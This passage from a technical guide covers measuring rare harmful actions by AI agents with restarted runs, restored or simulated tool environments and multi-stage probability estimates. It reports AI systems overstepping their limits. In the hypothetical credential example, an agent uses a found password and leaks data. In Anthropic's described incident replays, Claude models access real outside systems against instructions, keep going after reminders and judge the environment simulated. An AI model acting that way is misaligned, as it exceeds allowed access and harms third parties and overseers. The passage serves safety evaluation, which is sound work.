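At an early stage, the evaluator may be able to compare prefixes she wrote with prefixes the agent produced itself. Suppose she has 40 of the agent's own prefixes in which it has just found the credential. She writes 40 more for the same stage and samples 50 continuations from each of the 80 prefixes. The agent uses the credential in 5% of the continuations from its own prefixes and in 12% of those from hers. If the agent's prefixes vary moderately, as in the earlier example where half led to use 10% of the time and half never did, the 5% estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Chance is then unlikely to explain the gap, unless the prefixes she wrote vary far more.

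Next, she can look for the cause. If both sets contain the same kinds of prefix in different proportions, she can correct for this by reweighting the results. In the example at the start of this section, she could write some prefixes of each kind, measure rates of 0.001 and 0.05, and weight them by 90% and 10% to recover 0.0059. She needs the agent's own runs to know those weights, and she can't correct for a kind of prefix she never wrote. If the rates differ even between prefixes of the same kind, the wording or format is the likely cause, and she can fix it and compare again.

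Dividing the forced result at a later stage by the same factor of 2.4 may not correct it, because the distortion may grow as the behavior becomes more serious. A model resists text that goes against its inclinations far more than it resists harmless text. The distortion could also change direction, so that written prefixes overstate the probability that the agent uses a credential but understate the probability of the leak. A less cautious agent that sometimes logs in by itself may provide a better comparison for the later stage, although it may also react differently to written text. If forced and resampled results agree at two or three stages, she has better reason to trust a forced result at the next one, but she still hasn't measured whether they agree there.

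### When the reach probability is unknown

An evaluator who doesn't know R can still work out how rare the stage would have to be. Suppose the agent leaks data in 20% of forced continuations and she can accept one leak per million runs. If the agent leaks at most 20% of the time when it reaches the stage by itself, R must be below 0.000001/0.2, or 5 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 runs in which the agent never reaches the stage. Direct sampling would take about 3 million runs without a leak, five times as many. If the agent leaks more than 20% of the time when it reaches the stage by itself, 600,000 runs aren't enough.

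A harmful continuation shows that the agent can carry out the remaining steps, and that its training does not reliably stop it when it starts from the prefix. The evaluator also learns to watch for the situation in the prefix. Even without knowing how often that situation will occur, she can search ordinary runs for it or set the agent's software to halt the run whenever it occurs.

The evaluator learns less if every continuation from her written prefix is harmless than if some are harmful. The agent may be safe from that point, or it may have noticed that the prefix was inserted. Even if its refusal is genuine, she can't infer much about how it would act from different prefixes. For example, the agent might leak data 5% of the time from some prefixes it produces itself, and a thousand more refusals from hers wouldn't reveal this.

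An attacker who can edit the agent's history can put it directly into a state it would never reach by itself. For this risk, the relevant prefixes are those the attacker would write, and the reach probability is the chance that someone gains this access and tries, rather than the agent's own chance of getting there. A 20% leak rate from a written prefix is then direct evidence, provided the attacker could write something similar.

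## Random tool outputs and restored environments

What happens after a restart also depends on the tools, whether the agent or the evaluator wrote the prefix. The same web search can return different pages an hour later, and a test can pass on one run and time out on the next. An estimate of the probability of harm has to average over these differences as well as the agent's choices.

### Agent and environment factors

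Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a system that trains coding agents from saved midpoints, treat each turn of a run as two random draws. The agent draws an action, given its context, and the environment then draws an output and a new state, given its current state and the action. If h is the history, a an action and o a tool output, the probability of a trajectory is

P(a1 | h0) × P(o1 | h0, a1) × P(a2 | h1) × P(o2 | h1, a2) × …

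A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of each action a and each tool output o, given the full history before it, including the state of the machines. The agent determines the action probabilities, and the environment determines the output probabilities. The probability of harm is the sum of this product over every trajectory that ends in harm. If the evaluator changes only the agent and reweights the results, the output probabilities cancel out of the importance weights, but she still has to sample the outputs.

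Suppose the agent is about to search the company's internal wiki. One search in ten returns a page that exposes a credential. The agent goes on to leak data with probability 0.02 if it sees that page, and never otherwise. From the moment before the search, the probability of a leak is

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.002.

If the evaluator records one search result and reuses it in every continuation, her estimate will be either 0.02 or 0. Each figure is correct only for a prefix that already contains that result, not for the moment before the search. Nine times out of ten, she will record an ordinary result and conclude that the agent is safe from that point, however many continuations she runs.

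When the evaluator restarts from a saved prefix, she should keep the tool outputs it contains and resample only the later ones. In splitting, the saved prefixes already reflect the variation in earlier outputs, because about a tenth of those saved just after the search will contain the page.

### Replaying recorded outputs

The easiest way to handle tools after a restart is to look up each output in the record of an earlier run, which requires no working environment. This method estimates the chance of harm given that the tools return exactly those outputs. It works only while the agent repeats the recorded actions. If the agent opens a different file, the record has no output for it. Even the same command may need a different output if the agent has edited something since.

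Agents can quickly diverge from a recorded run. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through reference solutions to retail customer-service tasks and computed the probability of each possible next action. Within two tool calls after the point they were studying, the reference action was no longer the most likely one in a third to a half of the tasks, even though every tool output was genuine. An agent might follow a record of its own run for longer.

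The main experiment measured how much changing one tool output matters. It kept everything before that output identical, then either replaced a single order record with an error message or falsified one of the record's fields. The middle column of the table counts only tasks in which the model wasn't already almost certain of its next action.

| Changed output | Most likely next action changed | Where the changes led, at this and later steps |
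|---|---|---|
| Error message instead of the record | 15 of 22 tasks | 16 of 28 to re-reading data |
| Wrong order status | 6 of 20 tasks | 9 of 15 to an action that changes data, none to re-reading |
| Wrong payment method | 0 of 16 tasks | no changes |

The model mostly checked again after the error message, but often went on to change something after the false but plausible status. A file missing from a restored environment could therefore make the agent check when it would otherwise have acted.

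The experiment covered one model, one kind of task and one point in the run. Xu and colleagues also forced the later actions instead of letting the model continue freely, so they didn't measure outcomes. Looking at the most likely action can also miss changes in the risk of rare harm, because a changed output could raise the chance of a leak from 0.0001 to 0.01 without changing which action is most likely.

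### Restoring the environment and running it on

If the evaluator restores the real test environment and lets the tools run, her estimate of the continuation probability includes the environment's randomness. This is the factor she needs for the product if the test environment behaves like the one the agent will work in.

Restoring the environment adds little time. On a software-repair workload, *DeltaBox* measured 1.1 seconds to save a sandbox and 0.4 seconds to restore it with E2B, an existing sandbox system. Copying the files back, restarting the agent and re-running its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds. For the 35,400 continuations in the credential example, restoring would take about four hours of machine time with E2B or about six days by the slower method, while the runs themselves might take nine months.

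The agent's actions are also real, which makes them dangerous. If a continuation sends data out, the data must go to a machine the evaluator controls, and she has to make all 35,400 continuations safe.

### Simulating the outputs with a model

A second language model can write the tool outputs instead. *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan tool use, gives this model the task, the tool's description, the arguments and a shortened history of recent calls, and the model returns a short, plausible result. Simulated calls can't damage real systems, so the evaluator can include tools she could never let an agent use freely, but every action requires an extra model call.

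The result is the probability of harm in the simulated environment, which can differ from the probability in the real one. In the wiki example, if the simulator returns the exposing page in one search out of 100, the estimate is 0.0002, ten times too low. If it returns the page in every second search, the estimate is 0.01, five times too high. Each page might look realistic in both cases. A simulator that is given a shortened history can also contradict a file that the agent read 40 steps earlier.

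According to *EnvSimBench* (2026), two earlier projects that trained agents on simulated tools never defined fidelity as something to measure. *MCP-Persona* (2026) measured it for 14 tools from Lark, an office application. It took 50 records of real use, half of them failures, rebuilt the state before each one in its simulator, and compared the simulated responses with the real ones. The simulator, which is written as code, reproduced the structure of the real responses, while a simpler baseline returned generic errors where the real server gave specific codes.

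*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instead uses a model as a detector. The model receives the conversation and the next tool result, and scores how likely the result is to be real. About half of the results are real and the rest are simulated.

Both checks apply to one output at a time, so neither would reveal that a page appears too often. To find that out, the evaluator has to run the real tool repeatedly and count how often the page appears. In 400 real searches, she would expect about 40 exposing pages, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. Simulation may also change how the agent behaves. Anthropic had a Claude model simulate tool outputs when it resampled transcripts of security incidents, and it warns that the imperfect simulation may have made the tested model behave unrepresentatively.

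It often makes sense to use a real restored sandbox for files and commands, and to simulate only the services that the evaluator can't copy or safely expose.

### What to restore, and what can't be restored

Leaving no processes running is one way to keep a saved run's files and processes consistent. Liu and colleagues' software runs each command to completion and forbids background processes, so everything that lasts is on disk, and starting a fresh virtual machine with the saved disk fully restores the run. *TenonAgent* (2026), which frees memory by shutting down idle sandboxes, sets similar conditions. No later action may depend on a background program, an open network connection, a shell session or an interpreter's memory, and all lasting changes must be in designated directories. If a task breaks these conditions, the system keeps the sandbox running.

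An evaluator who adopts such rules changes the agent, because the agent includes its software. For example, if the deployed agent can leave a program running that sends data out an hour later, the restricted version can't show this behavior.

The restart point also matters because an agent may issue several tool calls in one turn. Liu and colleagues save only between turns, because partway through a turn the agent has already committed to the remaining calls and can't choose differently until they finish. If the first of three calls reveals the credential, the evaluator should therefore save the prefix after the third.

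Accounts and permissions are easy to overlook when restoring a run. When *Agent libOS* (2026), an experimental operating layer for agents, branches a saved run, it removes permissions that have since expired or been revoked, and leaves outside services in their present state. This is sensible in production, but in an evaluation it would give the continuations less access than the original run had, which alone could lower the leak rate. Elapsed time can also reduce access. If a login token lasts an hour and the evaluator restores the run the next day, the login fails. She can set the sandbox's clock back, but a remote server will still use its own clock.

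Even a perfect log doesn't establish the state of a remote service. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, list four ways in which a tool's response can differ from its effect. A request may take effect even though the reply times out, a change may not be visible immediately, a compound action may be only partly completed, or another process may have changed the data since the agent last looked. So if the log shows a timeout after "send email", the email may or may not have been sent, and an evaluator who rebuilds the prefix by re-running its commands may send it a second time.

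Open connections are also hard to restore. At the second stage of the credential example, the agent may have a remote shell open on another machine. The evaluator can copy her end of that connection 50 times, but the other machine still has only one session. She could run the other machine inside the test environment and save both machines together, or save the prefix just before the connection opens.

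She can't restore some things, such as a public website that has changed, an email somebody has read, or a colleague's reply. From the start of the first run, she has to use copies or simulations of these instead, so that the saved prefixes and the continuations run in the same environment.

The agent's context can also include a summary that its software wrote when the history grew too long. The evaluator should save that summary, because a new summary of the same log would be another random draw. The difference could matter. In one of Anthropic's incident transcripts, the model's answers about whether its actions had real effects shifted abruptly after such summaries. If the evaluator restarts from a point before the summary was written, she should let the software write a new one each time.

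Finally, she should reseed any random number generator in a restored memory snapshot, as well as the agent's own, or the tools may return the same "random" outputs in every continuation.

### Checking a restoration

The evaluator can first check the state by running the same harmless commands in the original and the restored environment and comparing the results. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's tool calls one by one against an explicit record of the environment's state and stop at the first call that is invalid in that state. Such a replay would show, for example, that a written prefix uses a file before anything has created it.

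But a rejected call doesn't prove that a prefix is false, since agents also make invalid calls in genuine runs. In one of Rezaeian and colleagues' setups, GPT-5.4 reached the right final result in 94% of tasks but got through only 47% of tasks without a rejected call. Evaluators can test a recorded prefix by checking whether the restored environment rejects the same calls as the original environment did.

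The second check compares behavior. The evaluator takes a random sample of complete runs, restores each one at step 10 regardless of what happened later, and runs one continuation from each. On average, the continuations should end like the originals. She can compare how often they finish the task, how many steps they take and how often they hit an error. With 400 runs in each group, she has about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the completion rate from 50% to 40%. She can't test the rare harm itself this way, and a restoration that passes on common events could still distort a rare one.

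### A test of restarts on coding tasks

The largest demonstration so far concerns task failure rather than harm. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a coding agent loses its chance of solving a task. They define the *prefix value* as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given step with its remaining step budget, which is a continuation probability with success as the outcome.

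They ran an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check the repair. They chose failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times. To rebuild the states of a run, they started a fresh container without network access and re-ran the recorded commands in order. After every command, they compared the output and a fingerprint of the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps and memory addresses. They saved the container every five steps at first and every ten later.

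From each saved point, they ran eight continuations with fresh random seeds, then added more around the largest drops in success rate, up to 32 per point. This produced curves for 47 failed runs from 15,576 continuations. Tests with a second, smaller agent produced 60 curves from 20,720 continuations. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 but in none of 32 from step 6, by which point it had turned to the wrong part of the code.

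The curves also show that reading a run is a poor way to find where its chance of success changed. Four judge models marked the first mistake in each run. At about two thirds of the marked steps that Shen and colleagues measured, the chance of success hadn't fallen. An evaluator who relies on a judge to find the point where harm becomes likely should expect similar errors.

As a check, they restarted five runs from the beginning and compared the results with ordinary runs of the same tasks. All five passed, but with only eight runs on each side, the test could not have detected even a drop from four successes to none.

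Of the 94 runs that Shen and colleagues tried to rebuild, 70 matched the record throughout. Nearly all the others failed because a command printed something random, such as a token or a list in arbitrary order, and the researchers dropped them. Dropping those runs is reasonable for their purpose but could badly bias an estimate of rare harm. In the wiki example, re-running the search returns the exposing page only one time in ten, so nine in ten of the dangerous prefixes would fail to match, compared with one in ten of the safe prefixes if the ordinary result is always the same. Prefixes containing the page would then make up about 1.2% of those kept instead of 10%, and the estimated probability of a leak would be about 0.00024, an eighth of the true value. A snapshot taken during the original run avoids this problem because the search doesn't have to be run again.

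The study has other limits. It measured large probabilities, and 8 to 32 continuations are too few to measure a chance of one in a thousand. All the curves come from failed runs, so their average isn't the average for a stage across all runs. Both agents belong to one model family and used the same software. For the larger agent, 31% of continuations ran out of steps, and when continuations had a full step budget, the largest drop came later in 4 of 10 runs. An evaluator estimating harm should still limit continuations to the steps left in the original run, as the study did, because the real agent would have no more than that.

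### Separating the agent's variance from the environment's

Let Y be 1 if a continuation ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) splits the variance of noisy scores by the law of total variance, which for a tool output o gives

Var(Y) = average over o of Var(Y | o) + variance over o of E(Y | o).

The first term comes from the agent and everything after the output, and the second from the output itself. In the wiki example, they are 0.00196 and 0.000036. The search result accounts for less than 2% of the variance of a single run, but the second term shrinks only when the evaluator draws more search results. The table shows the relative error for the same 10,000 continuations.

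| Search results drawn | Continuations from each | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 22% |

With ten search results, there is also a 35% chance that none contains the page, which makes the estimate zero. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise finds that, when coding agents are tested on rewritten versions of a problem, one run per version gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of runs. If a fresh output takes as many resources as a continuation, about seven continuations per output would be best in the wiki example.

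The evaluator can measure the split in much the same way as the variation between prefixes. Suppose she draws 200 search results and runs 50 continuations from each. If k of the 50 end in harm, k(50−k)/(50×49) estimates the agent's variance for that result, and she averages this over the 200. To estimate the environment's part, she takes the variance of the 200 harm rates and subtracts a fiftieth of that average, because each rate is noisy.

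Setting the agent's temperature to zero is not a good way to remove randomness. In 60,000 coding runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results still varied between identical runs at temperature zero. The setting can also change how the agent behaves. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Other parts of the test also add noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists rate limits, slow responses, retries and timeouts. A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same run, which the evaluator can measure by rerunning the judge on finished trajectories. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), this repeated judging alone gave two agents' success rates a standard deviation of just under one percentage point.

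Once the evaluator knows which output matters, she can make receiving it a stage. She runs 1,000 real searches, with queries the agent wrote, and finds the page in about 100. She then runs 5,000 continuations from prefixes that contain the page and sees about 100 leaks. The product of the two rates is again 0.002, with a relative error of about 14%, compared with 22% for 10,000 continuations from before the search. She still needs to run some continuations from the ordinary results to check the estimate's assumption that they never lead to a leak.

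## How errors compound over the steps

A simulated tool, an expired login or an oddly worded forced prefix can make the factor for one stage too high or too low. When the evaluator multiplies the factors, she multiplies these biases too. If every factor is 1.5 times its true value, the estimate is about 7.6 times the true probability after five stages (1.5^5) and about 58 times after ten.

Random errors grow more slowly than bias because some of them cancel. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others. On a logarithmic scale, these errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so their typical total size grows with the square root of the number of stages. The product is then typically off by a factor of about 2.5 after five stages and 3.6 after ten. Sampling more continuations reduces the product's sampling error but not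 its bias.

Biases in opposite directions can cancel, but biases with the same cause are unlikely to. If a simulator makes real systems look fake, the agent may become more willing to take every harmful step. To keep the overall estimate within a factor of two, the evaluator has to keep the bias in each stage's estimate below about 15% with five stages and 7% with ten.

Biases multiply across stages, which is a reason to use fewer stages than the sampling error alone would suggest. For a harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000, seven equal stages need 20,500 starts and three need 40,900. But if each stage's estimate is 10% too high, the final estimate is 95% too high with seven stages and 33% with three. Merging stages doesn't help if the bias comes from something that acts throughout the run, such as the simulator.

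### The agent's own mistakes

An agent's mistakes can also accumulate during a run, but this accumulation is part of the behavior the evaluator wants to measure. It biases her estimate only if her restarts change how often mistakes accumulate.

In the simplest model of how errors compound, each of N steps has the same probability p of being correct, regardless of the earlier steps, so the probability that all are correct is p^N. With p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat this model only as a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, because agents can recover from errors and one error can affect the next step.

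A second model uses illustrative numbers. At each step, a run without errors acquires one with probability 0.03, and a run with an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. If runs never recover from errors, about 10% have not failed after 100 steps. If a run with an error recovers with probability 0.25 at each step, that share rises to about 60%.

Real agents often don't recover from errors. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure appeared at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

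One mistake also seems to make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that hard tasks may explain part of such differences. Lee found that one unusual tool call more than doubles the chance of another. That result is less open to this objection because Lee compared calls within the same run.

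*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced this effect, but asking the model to check its work didn't remove it. According to a summary of this research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on a model's size and disappears when the model reasons before answering.

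An evaluator who shortens the context to save tokens may find the agent more careful than it would be with the full context. If she restarts the agent from tidy prefixes written by an expert, she leaves out the mistakes the agent would have made by that point. This could bias the estimate in either direction, because an agent confused by its earlier mistakes might delete the wrong files but might also fail to complete a long attack.

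### Rates across all runs

Each factor in the chain rule is the probability of a step given all the earlier steps. Unconditional rates are easier to get because the evaluator can count them across all runs without restarting any, but multiplying them can give a badly wrong estimate.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two steps are dependent, multiplying their success rates can give the wrong probability that both succeed. In its example, an agent's two steps depend on the same coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, and both succeed together half the time, but the product of their rates is one quarter. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still one quarter, but they never succeed together.

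Lin and colleagues also derive the error for any number of steps. Their formulas are about successful steps, but the algebra holds for any yes-or-no events, including harmful steps. Let pk be the fraction of all runs that include step k, qk the fraction among runs that have already taken every earlier step, and R the probability that a run includes all T steps. Then

R − p1·p2·…·pT = Σ (q1·…·qk−1) × (qk − pk) × (pk+1·…·pT), with k running from 2 to T.

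Each term in the sum gives the effect of replacing one unconditional rate with the conditional one. Since no factor exceeds 1, the total error is at most the sum of the gaps |qk − pk|. Each gap is

qk − pk = ρk × √(pk(1 − pk)) × √((1 − Rk−1)/Rk−1),

where Rk−1 is the probability that a run has taken the first k−1 steps, and ρk is the correlation between having done so and taking step k. If these correlations are all positive, the product of the unconditional rates is too low.

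The last square root becomes very large when the earlier steps are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 has taken all the earlier steps, 1% of all runs include the next step, and the correlation is only 0.05. The conditional rate is then about 51%, roughly 50 times the unconditional rate. Weak correlations between the steps therefore don't make it safe to multiply the unconditional rates.

The bound is much less useful than the exact formula. In a representative case with 20 steps, Lin and colleagues find that it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, which makes it uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The bound also limits the absolute error, so even a value of 0.001 would not help with a harm whose probability is 1 in 100,000.

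Success at one step was positively correlated with success at others in both models tested on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that agents carry out through text commands. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the unconditional success rates was lower than the actual chance that every step so far had succeeded. These were ordinary tasks, so the size of the effect could be quite different for harmful steps.

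*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite, that positively correlated errors make a run without errors less likely than independent errors would. The coin example contradicts this. When both steps succeed on heads, their errors are perfectly correlated and the chance of two successes is 0.5, which is higher than the upper limit of about 0.29 that the paper derives for this case.

### A small group of dangerous runs

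The error can be enormous when a few runs are much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose a harm requires four steps. The agent takes each step with probability 0.9 in 1% of runs and with probability 0.001 in the other 99%. The average rate for each step across all runs is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or just under 1%.

| Step | Rate across all runs | Rate among runs that took the earlier steps | Share of dangerous runs among those that have taken this step and all earlier ones |
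|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00999 | 0.00999 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.00999 | 0.811 | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.00999 | 0.900 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.00999 | 0.900 | almost 100% |
| Product | 1 in 100 million | 0.66% | |

The true probability is 0.01 × 0.9^4, or about 0.66%, because the safer runs contribute almost nothing. Multiplying the average rates gives an estimate about 660,000 times too low. Lin and colleagues' bound is uninformative here because the gaps add up to about 2.6, which is more than 1.

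An evaluator who restarts from the agent's own complete prefixes gets the right answer even if she doesn't know there are two groups. Of the prefixes she saves after the first step, 90% come from the dangerous group, so she measures a rate of about 0.81 for the second step. Restarting this way works because a complete prefix preserves whatever makes the run dangerous, which might be a tool output, an unusual task, or a sentence of reasoning such as "the rules probably don't apply to test servers".

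If that sentence makes the run dangerous, an evaluator who leaves the reasoning out of her prefixes also removes the sentence, and the agent has to write new reasoning after each restart. In the worst case, only 1% of restarts become dangerous again, whatever the agent did before. She then measures a rate of just under 1% at every stage, and the product of these rates is again 1 in 100 million.

The actions left in the prefix would probably prevent such a complete loss, because an agent that sees it has already used a stolen password may reason its way to the same view again. If this happens in half of the restarts, the last three factors are each about 0.45 instead of 0.81, 0.90 and 0.90, and the estimate is 0.09%, about seven times too low.

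The same method also works when the dangerous group consists of particular tasks, because the prefix includes the task prompt. But the evaluator would lose the connection between the stages if she measured the first step on one set of tasks and the later steps on another.

### Failed attempts that stay in the context

An agent that fails at something often tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this as two error rates per step, one for the first attempt and a higher one for every attempt after a failure. If p0 is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and p1 the chance for each later one, the chance of success within K attempts is

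p0 + (1 − p0) × [1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)].

Yang applied the model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, Verdent would have solved 98.6% within three. To match the observed 81.2%, p1, the chance that an attempt succeeds after a failed one, has to be 0.113. If each attempt has eight steps, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold after a failure, from 0.034 to 0.239.

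The model's close fit is weak evidence that failed attempts cause later ones to fail. Yang calculated p1 from the 81.2% that the model was supposed to explain, so the fit is guaranteed. Differences between tasks could explain the figures equally well. If the agent could never solve 18.8% of the issues and had a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on every attempt, it would also score about 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three, even if failed attempts had no effect on later ones.

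Yang's other data show how large the effect of such differences can be. Two coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made five fresh attempts at each task. If the attempts had been independent, the agents would have been expected to solve 86.7% and 79.0% of the tasks, but they solved 49.5% and 44.1%. Yang attributes these gaps to some tasks being harder than others. Here too, one average rate covers a mixed population of tasks with very different chances of success.

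A harmful step can involve retries too. If the credential agent's first login fails, the failure may make the agent more likely to look for another password or to ask for help. Whichever explanation of Verdent's results is right, the evaluator shouldn't apply the first-attempt rate to attempts that follow a failure. She can save prefixes that contain failed logins and measure what the agent does next.

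Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) qualifies this advice, because deleting the record of a mistake doesn't undo its effects. For example, if a failed login has locked an account, an agent with a cleared history won't know why the account is locked. An evaluator should clear the context only where the agent's own software would, and should leave the machines as they were after the failed attempt.

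### Anthropic's replays of security incidents

Anthropic's 2026 alignment assessment of four security incidents provides the main evidence of how strongly a harmful decision depends on the run that precedes it. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and their instructions ruled out internet access. A configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

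Anthropic examined three of the incidents closely, partly by resampling. For this, it cut a transcript at a point of interest, sometimes edited the text before the cut, and had the model continue for one or more turns, with simulated tool outputs in the longer replays. A grader model then checked whether the tested model had taken the harmful action.

Anthropic acknowledges that this method's simulation is imperfect. The replays also don't cover the whole run, so a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing harmful behavior already in the transcript. Anthropic couldn't check all of the grader's decisions by hand, and it trusts comparisons between versions of a replay more than any single rate.

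Context can greatly change how a model interprets the same evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool output from its incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. An evaluator who tested the model's caution with short, separate prompts would have expected a much more careful agent.

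Anthropic also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, then measured how often the model stopped.

| Turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context after three turns, but the model was much less likely to follow it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. A stage defined as "has received a reminder" would therefore include prefixes with very different continuation probabilities.

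Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the chance that the model receives a reminder and carries on for four turns in a row. If she measures only the first turn, finds a 10% chance of carrying on, and assumes the same rate for the other three, she gets 0.10⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The rates in the table give 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.60, or about 1.5%, roughly 150 times higher.

Even the 1.5% could be too low. In the replays with older reminders, the turns after the reminder apparently came from the original run, in which the model had received no reminder, so these replays started from forced prefixes. A model that had actually read the reminder and carried on for three turns might have written down a reason for ignoring it, and might then stop in fewer than 40% of cases.

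### Whether decisions to stop are independent

In another incident, an internal research model eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to 10 actions at a time. The model backed down in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The model's chance of stopping during a longer run depends on how its decisions are related. If each block of ten actions gives it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions is 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. If the decisions are fully correlated, a model that hasn't stopped in the first ten actions never will, so the chance stays at 5.5%. Anthropic says it doesn't know which possibility is closer to the truth.

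The next table adds a hypothetical case between the two, in which one replay in ten has a 55% chance of stopping in each block and the other nine never stop.

| Relation between blocks | Stops within 10 actions | Stops within 100 | Stops within 1,000 | Stops in the second block, if still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.5% | 43% | 99.7% | 5.5% |
| One replay in ten can stop | 5.5% | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |
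| Fully correlated | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0% |

All three cases agree with the measured 5.5%, so more replays of the same length can't distinguish them, but longer replays could. Suppose the evaluator starts 1,000 replays and about 945 are still going after ten actions. If she continues those for another ten, she should see about 52 stops with independent blocks, 25 in the mixed case, and none with full correlation. The original run contained more than 1,300 actions, so the figures for 1,000 actions cover a realistic length.

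Other replays suggest that the decisions are at least partly correlated. The model backed down every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, but never when the statement was that the environment was simulated. Earlier in the run, the model had considered this question at length, and in 75% of replays of that period, it concluded that the environment was simulated. Such a conclusion stays in the context and can influence every later decision.

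New evidence can still change the model's decision, as it did in the original run, so full correlation also seems unlikely. Some of the effect may come from inserting any text at all, since even a neutral statement raised the rate of backing down from 5.5% to 14%.

### What would turn the replays into a risk estimate

The replays measure what a model does once it is already in serious trouble. To estimate how often a model would keep attacking a real system, an evaluator would also need several reach probabilities:

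- the chance that an exercise has an open internet connection by mistake
- the chance that the model then starts acting against systems outside the exercise
- the chance that it goes on to a situation like the one in the replay

She would multiply these by a continuation probability averaged over all the ways the model reaches that situation. Each replayed transcript shows only one of those ways, and Anthropic chose the transcripts because the runs had gone badly. Results can differ greatly between transcripts. At the points where the original models took harmful actions, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Mythos 5 transcript but in almost no replays of the internal model's transcript. Opus 5 hadn't written either transcript, and Anthropic warns that such replays aren't a reliable guide to how it would behave in a run of its own.

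Anthropic's searches for incidents don't provide the missing probabilities. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found the first three incidents. These involved six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. It came across the fourth incident, a single run, separately. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Seven runs made up the four incidents, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the later search covered so many other kinds of work. Neither rate shows how often a particular model reaches the replayed situation.

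Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercises and ran models through it from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These runs avoid inherited transcripts, but an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful behavior. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment.

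To see how much the unknown factors matter, suppose the three reach probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 5% and 20%, so that one exercise in 100,000 arrives at a situation like the internal model's. The probability that the model then continues for another 100 actions is 57% if its decisions are independent and 94.5% if they are fully correlated. The resulting risk is between 6 and 9 in a million, so independence makes less than a twofold difference. Over 1,000 actions, the probability of continuing is 0.35% if the decisions are independent and still 94.5% if they are fully correlated, a difference of about 270 times. In every case, a tenfold error in any reach probability would change the estimate tenfold.

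## Testing the estimate against known rates and other methods

Checking an estimate of 1 in 100,000 directly takes millions of runs, and an evaluator who could do that many wouldn't need the estimate. She can instead test the same procedure on outcomes common enough to count, and see whether it stays accurate for rarer ones. She can also compare its estimates with those from methods that make different assumptions.

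### A blind test on an easier version

First she changes the task until the harm happens in a few percent of runs. For the credential task, she might put the password in a file that the failing test reads, and give the agent a stronger reason to log in. Suppose the agent then passes each of the three stages 30% of the time, so that 2.7% of runs end in a leak. She proceeds as follows:

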